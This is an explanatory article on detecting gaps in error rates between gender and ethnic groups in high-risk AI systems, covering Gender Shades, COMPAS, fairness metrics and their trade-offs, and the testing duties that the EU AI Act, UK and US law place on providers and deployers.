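# Detecting disparate error rates by gender and ethnicity in high-risk AI systems

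## What a disparate error rate is and why overall accuracy hides it

All AI systems that classify people, for example as likely fraudsters or as matches for a face on a watchlist, make mistakes. A disparate error rate is a difference between groups in how often a system makes mistakes about them. Because of a mistake, someone can lose a job, a loan or a benefit payment, or be arrested. Overall accuracy, the usual headline measure of a system's quality, can be very high even when most of the mistakes affect one group.

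### The error rates, from one table

Suppose a benefits office runs software over 1,000 claims, of which 100 come from people who are not entitled to the money.

| | Not entitled | Entitled |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | 80 | 45 |
| System does not flag it | 20 | 855 |

The 45 entitled people whom the system flagged are false positives, and the false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The 20 people whom it missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Each rate's denominator includes only people with the same true answer, so neither rate depends on how many people have the other answer. The base rate is the share of people for whom the condition is true, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, but software that flagged nobody would reach 90%.

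A flag usually comes from a score, often an estimated probability, and a threshold that turns the score into a decision. In the notation of *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a model gives each person a score R and predicts "yes" when R is at or above the threshold τ (R ≥ τ). Raising the threshold means fewer flags, which generally lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate (University of Toronto lecture slides). A model's error rates therefore depend on the threshold chosen.

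Now split the people into groups. Take 10,000 people whom the system ought not to flag, 9,000 in one group and 1,000 in another. The system wrongly flags 1% of the larger group (90 people) and 10% of the smaller (100 people). The overall false positive rate is an average weighted by group size:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

A reader can't recover the 1% and 10% rates from the overall rate of 1.9%, because two groups at 1.9% each would produce the same figure. Yet the smaller group makes up a tenth of the people and receives more than half of the wrong flags. Worse, a developer who watches only the overall rate can improve it while neglecting the smaller group. For example, halving the larger group's rate to 0.5% lowers the overall rate to 1.45% but raises the ratio between the two groups' rates from ten to twenty.

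Real spreads can be wider than this. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports how models that look for an enlarged heart performed across patient groups that an algorithm found in the data. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, partly because the condition was much more common in some groups than in others. The false negative rate, which does not depend on how common the condition is, ranged from 2% to 90%.

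### Gender Shades

The best-known demonstration came from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, who tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They first looked at two existing sets of test faces and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. So they built their own, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type because ethnic categories shift between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran three products on the portraits. These are the percentages of faces that each product put in the wrong gender:

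| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have seen accuracies of 88% to 94%, but darker women made up 21.3% of the portraits and between 61% and 72% of the errors. The Face++ row shows why a tester has to look at combined groups, which are defined by two attributes at once. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker faces overall, but 0.7% for darker men and 34.5% for darker women.

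The study named the three companies, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested their systems again. By August 2018 all three had released new versions. Error rates on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error fell too. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker women.

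Publicity probably helped improve the products, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies may also have tuned their software to this kind of portrait. In a replication of the test, IBM reported 3.46% error on darker women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% for the same group.

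### Where the gaps come from

People usually first attribute a group's higher error rate to too few training examples. A model learns less about a group that appears rarely in its training data, and Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that this can happen even when the data represent the population accurately, because a minority is then small in the data too. The effect may be weaker than commonly thought. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deleted growing shares of the disadvantaged group, up to all of it, from the training data of seven datasets and kept the test data intact. Underrepresentation did less damage than they had expected from the literature. Adding data is not a sure remedy either. In the intensive-care records used in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), the effect of added data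 on a group depended considerably on whether it brought the average outcome in the model closer to the group's own.

Poorer input quality can produce a gap even in a well-trained model. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and an underexposed face carries less information. To test whether this explained their results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and pose and included both lighter and darker faces. The gap persisted, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits were on darker women. Image quality therefore did not fully explain the gap in that study, though posed portraits are easier to classify and the researchers expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

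Biased labels are harder to see. A label is the "right answer" from which a model learns, and it may be wrong more often for one group. For example, doctors underdiagnose some patients, and police arrest more people in the neighbourhoods they patrol most. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative before training. When a model could not easily distinguish the groups in the images, they found no significant harm, since the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. When it could, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that label bias does most damage in combination with proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group, such as a first name on a CV. Proxies remain in the data even if a developer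 deletes the gender column. Labels also matter when a developer sets the threshold. In a breast-imaging study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), the share of actual positive cases that the model caught in the largest group fell to 52% when researchers chose the threshold on mislabelled data, but fell only slightly when they chose it on clean labels. A test set with the same bad labels would hide this harm, because the tester would count agreement with the wrong labels as accuracy.

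Groups can have different error rates without any fault in the model if their base rates, the shares of people who have the condition, really differ. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60%, and in both groups exactly that percentage of the people with each score have the condition. The system flags anyone who scores above 50%. In one group of 1,000 people, 200 score 60%, so the base rate is 28%. In another group of 1,000, 800 score 60%, so the base rate is 52%. The false positive rate is 11% in the first group and 67% in the second, while the false negative rate is 57% in the first and 8% in the second. Pfohl and colleagues prove that even the best possible predictor does not usually have equal error rates when groups differ in this way. Gaps in error rates therefore need careful interpretation, but a difference in base rates is a weak reason to ignore them, because the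 recorded rates may come from biased labels. In the COMPAS data on American defendants, for example, 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants have no recorded reoffence, but the records depend on whom the police arrest.

Applying one threshold to groups with different score distributions can produce different error rates, even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group has the condition, and the model gives everyone in the first group a score of 90% or 10% and everyone in the second a score of 60% or 40%. All of these scores are accurate probabilities. At a threshold of 70%, the system flags nobody in the second group, so it misses every case there, and it wrongly flags 10% of unaffected people in the first group. At a threshold of 50%, it still wrongly flags 10% of unaffected people in the first group, but also 40% in the second. Lowering the threshold reverses which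 group has the higher false positive rate. IBM's gender classification software had a similar pattern of scores, which were close to 1 for lighter faces and spread between about 0.75 and 1 for darker women.

### Unequal errors, unequal selection and unlawful discrimination

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing the right answer for each case, while comparing selection rates requires only the share of each group that the system picks. Either disparity can occur without the other. If a hiring tool picks 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are equal, but all 30 men may be qualified while 15 of the 30 women are not, and the tool may have rejected many better-qualified women. A tool that made no mistakes would still pick men and women at different rates if the share of qualified applicants (the base rate) differed between them. Which measure a tester should use,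 and what to do when measures conflict, depends on how the system is used.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that an error rate alone cannot establish. According to Meding, EU law distinguishes two forms. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute such as ethnic origin, and it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but the organisation can defend the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. A system with a large gap in error rates may therefore be lawful, and one with equal error rates may still break the law. It is still unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises discrimination that appears only for a combination of two attributes. Gender Shades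 found the worst error rates in such a combined group.

### Which systems count as high-risk, and who answers for them

The EU's AI Act attaches its strictest general duties, including duties to look for bias, to systems that it calls high-risk. The label describes what a system is for and implies nothing about how well it works. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 6* there are two routes to it. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law already demands an outside assessment of the product; many medical devices come in this way. The other is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as amended in July 2026, and it includes:

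- software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates
- software that assesses a person's creditworthiness
- software with which public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits
- remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd

The high-risk categories are narrower than their headings suggest. Remote identification does not include confirming that a traveller is the person in the passport, and the credit entry excludes the detection of financial fraud. A listed system can also avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which the provider specifies.

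Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. A ministry that builds a system for its own staff is both. A gap in error rates can arise from how the provider trains the model or from how the deployer uses it. For example, a police force may set a lower threshold or use worse images than the provider tested. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that deployers' actions can also cause the kinds of bias the law covers.

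### The order of work

Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, trace bias to every stage of a system's life, from data collection to use after release, so a tester who computes a few rates at the end of development will miss some of it. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Establish whether the system is high-risk, what the law requires and whether the duty falls on the provider or the deployer.
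2. Choose the groups, including combined groups, the error measure and the largest tolerable gap, before seeing any results.
3. Assemble test data with trustworthy right answers, a group label for each person and enough people in the smallest group.
4. Run the system at the threshold it will have in use, and compute each group's error rates with their margins of uncertainty.
5. If there is a gap, look for its cause, then change the data, the model or the threshold, restrict the use, or abandon the system.
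6. Record the method and the results for each group, so that deployers and authorities can check them.
7. Test again where the system is in use, on the people and the inputs it actually meets there.

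## What the law requires to be tested, and from when

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has to work out its testing duty from Articles 9, 10 and 15, which cover risk management, data and accuracy. The Act has no rule that a provider must compute error rates for women and men, or for each ethnic group, and withdraw the system if they differ by more than a set amount. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the amendments of July 2026 moved one paragraph of Article 10 elsewhere and otherwise left the substance of these articles unchanged. The amendments made a bigger change to the dates from which the articles apply.

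### Article 9: a pass mark fixed in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must first reduce risks by redesigning the system, as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain and give deployers information and training. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

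The provider must test the system before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a pass mark, such as a maximum error rate, rather than the score above which a system flags someone. Setting the metrics and thresholds in advance matters because a provider that chose its measure after seeing the results could often find one that made the system look good.

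Article 9 implies that companies should measure error rates by group but does not require them to. Suppose a company sells software that screens CVs. It is foreseeable that the software will reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so the company has to estimate this risk. It can hardly do so without comparing false negative rates by gender. But Article 9 lets the company choose the metric. If the company tested only for 90% overall accuracy, it would still have a metric and a threshold defined in advance. An authority that objected would have to argue that the company had overlooked a foreseeable risk or chosen an unsuitable metric. That argument should be easy to make in hiring, but it would be harder for a combination of gender and ethnicity that nobody had thought to examine.

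### Article 10: examining the data for bias

Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training data, validation data (used to tune the model) and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom deployers will use the system, and reflect the setting in which it will be used, so official portraits of members of parliament would be poor test data for a camera in a railway station. For software that involves no model training, these rules apply only to the test data.

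On a literal reading, a provider could do much of what the law requires without running the model, since counting the women in a dataset is one way of examining it for bias. But a count is a poor guide to error rates, which can differ even between groups that are equally well represented in the data.

On the broader and more plausible reading, Article 10 also implies a per-group test, although a provider could find some support in the wording for disputing this. The article covers test data, which are meant to be run through the system. The new Article 4a lets providers, under strict conditions, use special category data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias "in relation to high-risk AI systems", not only in datasets. A provider also cannot easily judge whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to discrimination without seeing what the model does with it.

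Deployers have fewer duties. Article 4a gives them a similar permission but states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, but does not expressly require them to measure error rates. The EU's AI Office must draw up a template questionnaire for that assessment.

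### Article 15: accuracy without groups

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article itself sets none.

Article 15 does not mention groups, and the consistency it requires is over time. A system could have the same overall error rate year after year despite a large gap in error rates between groups. The article mentions bias only for systems that keep learning after release, because their biased outputs can influence later inputs.

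The Act's clearest references to accuracy by group are in its documentation rules. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover degrees of accuracy for specific groups. Because a provider cannot honestly report accuracy it has not measured, these two provisions probably do more than Article 15 to make providers test each group.

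### Who checks the provider's work

Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the requirements. Under Article 43, the type of system determines who carries out the assessment. An outside assessor needs official approval, and EU law calls it a notified body.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, benefits, police risk scoring and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
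| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, in all other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

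When a biometric system is intended for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, acts as the notified body. An outside assessor can check the provider's work because Annex VII gives it access to the provider's datasets and requires it to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. In a self-assessment, the provider chooses the metric and the pass mark and also decides whether its system has passed.

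The European standards are unfinished. Until there are harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements, a company that sells face recognition for use on crowds must get an outside assessment. Once standards exist and the company applies them in full, it may assess itself. Completing the standards could therefore make tests more uniform but also remove the only compulsory outside check that Article 43 provides for the uses in Annex III. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses listed there.

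A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A gap in error rates could therefore widen after release without requiring a new assessment, and would have to be detected through monitoring.

### The dates, and the systems that escape them

The duties for the uses in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and because it expected that keeping the original date would raise costs unjustifiably. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set the new dates, which are in the table. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

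Many older systems will remain outside the rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore buy CV-screening software in 2029 that nobody has had to test under Article 9. Software changes more often than most products, so this exemption may end quickly, depending on what the authorities count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities, such as a benefits office's old fraud model, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

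The duties for regulated products may also be reduced before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and providers may then be exempt from parts of Articles 9 to 15. The exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection. In drafting them, the Commission will have to consider whether general safety rules for medical devices protect patients against unequal error rates as well as the Act does.

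### What the European standards add so far

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and the European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Use of them is voluntary, but if a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

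Only the quality management standard is ready. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it as published and the standards on risk management, bias, datasets and computer vision evaluation as in development. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the EU cited the quality management standard in its Official Journal on 14 October, and that the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month.

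The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is further along. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafting committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of the draft from the German standards body DIN, gives the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026.

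Neither draft appears to limit how far error rates may differ between groups. According to its scope, the risk draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex on setting these criteria when fundamental rights are at stake gives providers some help, but they still have to decide how much worse a system may perform for one group than for another. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the bias draft as providing concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in both data and models. The draft's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". On that wording, the companies' own specification helps to determine which bias the draft covers.

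The drafting procedure may also limit what critics can change. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two organisations may skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome, leaving the enquiry comments for the next version. If the bias draft takes this route, the first edition may be published without changes in response to objections about its treatment of fairness, and providers could rely on that edition once the EU cites it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop the AI standards.

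### Should the law have set a number?

Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over what counts as fair. The Act's wording supports this argument, since it doesn't mention false positive or false negative rates or set a maximum permitted gap between groups. Two providers of similar hiring tools could choose different measures and limits, and both could declare that they comply.

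The strongest argument for the open wording is that no single limit would suit every use. Suppose the law allowed a gap of up to two percentage points in false positive rates. A face recognition system that wrongly matched 0.01% of white passers-by and 1.01% of Black passers-by would pass, even though in a crowd with 100,000 people from each group it would wrongly match 10 white people and 1,010 Black people. A fraud model with rates of 20% and 23% would fail. A limit on the ratio has the opposite problem. If one group's rate could be at most double the other's, a system that wrongly matched one in 100,000 people from one group and three in 100,000 from the other would fail, while a system with rates of 20% and 38% would pass.

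Which kind of error is more harmful also varies by use. A false positive in fraud detection may stop an innocent person's benefits, while a false negative in cancer screening may delay treatment. Where base rates really differ between groups, strictly requiring equal error rates could push providers towards less accurate systems.

The variety of uses is a good reason not to set one number for the whole Act, but a weaker reason not to set one for each use. Lawmakers or standards bodies could set a limit on false matches for police face recognition and a quite different limit for credit scoring, or at least name the error that a provider must measure. The variety of uses also does not explain why the provider should make the choice. Providers must define their metrics beforehand, which stops them from moving the pass mark after the test but not from setting a lenient one at the start. The criticism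 that providers choose the pass mark is therefore stronger than the criticism that the Act sets no number.

Outsiders have some means of challenging a provider's choice. Under the amended Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. Ordinary discrimination law also already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Napolitano recounts that in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way, and that France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a large gender gap in who saw the advertisements. This was a gap in selection rates, which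 are easier for outsiders to measure than error rates.

### Britain: the duty on the user

British law puts the main burden on public bodies that use a system. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to face recognition in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a challenge to the force's use of cameras that compared passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist.

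The court held that the force had breached its duty because it had never tried to establish, by itself or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court ruled that this did not release the force from its duty. It also ruled that having an officer look at each match before anyone acted on it was not enough to meet the duty.

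The force had offered figures on the gender and ethnicity of the people the system flagged. The judges saw that these figures could not show whether error rates differed between groups, because the system deleted everyone else's faces almost at once. The force had no denominator for calculating any group's false positive rate, so somebody had to test the software separately from its live use.

*Bridges* gives public bodies a clearer reason to test than the AI Act gives deployers, and the duty it concerns already applies. But it does not set a measure or a limit either, and the duty does not cover private employers or lenders in their ordinary business. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for police use of face recognition.

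### The United States: a state law under revision and a federal retreat

Colorado passed the broadest American counterpart to the AI Act in May 2024. As enacted, the law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. It did not specify which error measure to use or how large a gap between groups is permitted. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 so that it could reconsider the content. The 2024 duties and the new start date may have changed since, so companies would need to check the current statute before relying on either.

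US federal policy has turned against the doctrine of disparate impact, one of the main legal reasons to look for gaps in error rates. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, much like indirect discrimination in EU law. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds, and a further executive order, aimed at state AI laws, singled out Colorado's for criticism.

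An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue an employer over a screening tool even if no agency takes up their case. New York City also requires employers to publish audits of such tools, though these audits compare selection rates rather than error rates.

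## Setting the groups, the error measure and the tolerable gap before testing

The AI Act and its draft standards do not set an error measure or a limit on the gap, so whoever tests a system has to decide which groups to compare, which mistakes to count and how large a gap to accept. For biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) already explains how to do this. A tester who follows it writes a plan before running the system, naming the groups, the error measures, the formula for the gap and the size of gap that would matter. The standard excludes software that estimates gender, such as the products in Gender Shades, but the same kind of plan would suit a hiring tool or a diagnostic model.

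### Starting from the harm

In police face recognition, the false positive rate is the first to compare across groups, because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after software matched his face to the suspect's. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people. With software that looks for tumours, the worst mistake is usually a missed case, so the false negative rate comes first.

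The tester first has to define "positive". A good borrower whom a credit model turns down is a false positive if the model predicts default, but a false negative if it predicts repayment. In hiring, where a positive is a selection, the applicant's main grievance is the false negative, in which the tool rejects a qualified person.

The harm from a wrong flag also depends on how the flag is used. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, contrasts courts that punish high-risk people more severely with a federal probation tool that helps officers direct efforts at reducing risk. Being wrongly flagged as high-risk leads to harsher punishment in those courts but may help someone on probation.

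Chouldechova also cites estimates that a false negative in this field costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false positive. Such estimates can help a court choose a threshold. But even if false negatives are worse overall, that doesn't justify one ethnic group bearing more of the false positives, because false negatives mostly harm the victims of later crimes, while false positives mostly harm defendants who would not have reoffended.

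Some systems sort people into more than two categories, such as credit tiers or levels of urgency in a hospital. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn that comparing one category with all the others combined can miss gaps. For example, a triage tool could downgrade the same share of emergency patients in two groups, but rate most of those in one group "routine" and most of those in the other "urgent", which is a less serious error.

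### The measures and their formulas

Each measure compares counts from a table like the benefits office's. True positives (TP) are affected people whom the system flags, and true negatives (TN) are unaffected people whom it does not flag. The system's mistakes are false positives (FP), who are unaffected people it flags, and false negatives (FN), who are affected people it misses.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Formula for each group |
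|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unaffected people whom the system flags | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of affected people whom it misses | FNR = FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | FPR and FNR |
| Equal precision, or predictive parity | Share of flagged people who are affected | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration | Share of affected people at each score s | P(affected, given score s) |
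| Impact ratio of 1 | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group, divided by the highest group's rate |

People often confuse the false positive rate, the chance that the system will flag an innocent claimant, with precision, the chance that a flagged claimant has broken the rules. An innocent claimant cares about the first, while an investigator with a list of flagged claimants cares about the second.

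Calibration doesn't require a threshold. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that this makes it useful where a score only informs a doctor or a judge and there is no fixed decision rule to test. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose 5% of borrowers in one group default and 15% in another, and a model scores every borrower at their group's default rate. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a lender that refuses anyone above 10% would accept the whole first group and reject the whole second, including the 85% who would have repaid.

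The impact ratio compares only selection rates, so it can be perfect even when error rates are very unequal. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified, and a hiring tool selects 50 from each. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the tool selects 45 qualified people from the first group and only 30 from the second, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. For the second group, the tool does little better than random selection, which would pick about 25 qualified applicants.

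When base rates differ between groups, equal selection rates may not be the right goal. Grazioso and colleagues consider error rates and precision more relevant in medicine.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 these measures produced conflicting public assessments of COMPAS, Northpointe's software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and, for most of its analysis, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

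| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score, while white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who did to get a low score.

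Northpointe replied that COMPAS predicted equally well for both groups, arguing that "a given COMPAS score translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism" whatever the defendant's race (quoted in *Fairness in machine learning*, 2020). Other researchers confirmed that the scores were well calibrated by race, and ProPublica's own table shows similar precision for the two groups. ProPublica also found that the software ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups. The riskier of two people got the higher score 62.5% of the time among white defendants and 62.3% of the time among Black defendants.

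COMPAS scores were not calibrated across gender. Of the women rated high-risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Passing a calibration test for one attribute is therefore weak evidence that a system would pass for another.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about race. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system rightly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of precision. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N unaffected people gives the false positive rate:

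FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both:

- With a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%.
- With a base rate of 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%.

A developer could instead equalise the error rates at 20% each. Precision would then stay at 80% in the first group but fall to 50% in the second. Selection rates would also differ, at 50% and 32%, giving an impact ratio of 0.64.

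The equation leaves some choice about which error rates differ between groups. In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The ratio reached 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which outweighed the effect of its slightly higher precision for Black defendants. With precision unchanged, COMPAS could in principle have had a false positive rate of 23% for both groups, but it would then have missed about 62% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones.

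Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They asked for calibration, in the strict sense that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are affected, and for two kinds of balance: affected people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unaffected people. Call these averages y and x. Calibration means that a group's scores, added up, equal its number of affected people, so in each group

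p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the model predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold together only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Their theorem also applies to human judgement.

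Mathematics alone cannot determine which measure COMPAS should have satisfied. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If 200 of 1,000 people who will not reoffend get a high score, the rate is 20%. If the police then start arresting another 1,000 people who are obviously harmless, and the software gives them all low scores, the rate falls to 10% although nobody's treatment has improved.

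However, Kleinberg and colleagues note that the people in the higher-scoring group who do not reoffend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. This point seems to matter more when a flag leads to detention, because accurate predictions about other people do not help someone who is wrongly detained. When a score only helps a doctor decide whom to examine more closely, there is a stronger case for putting calibration first. For high-risk uses generally, a sensible plan sets the pass mark on the most harmful error and reports precision or calibration beside it, so that readers can see the trade-off.

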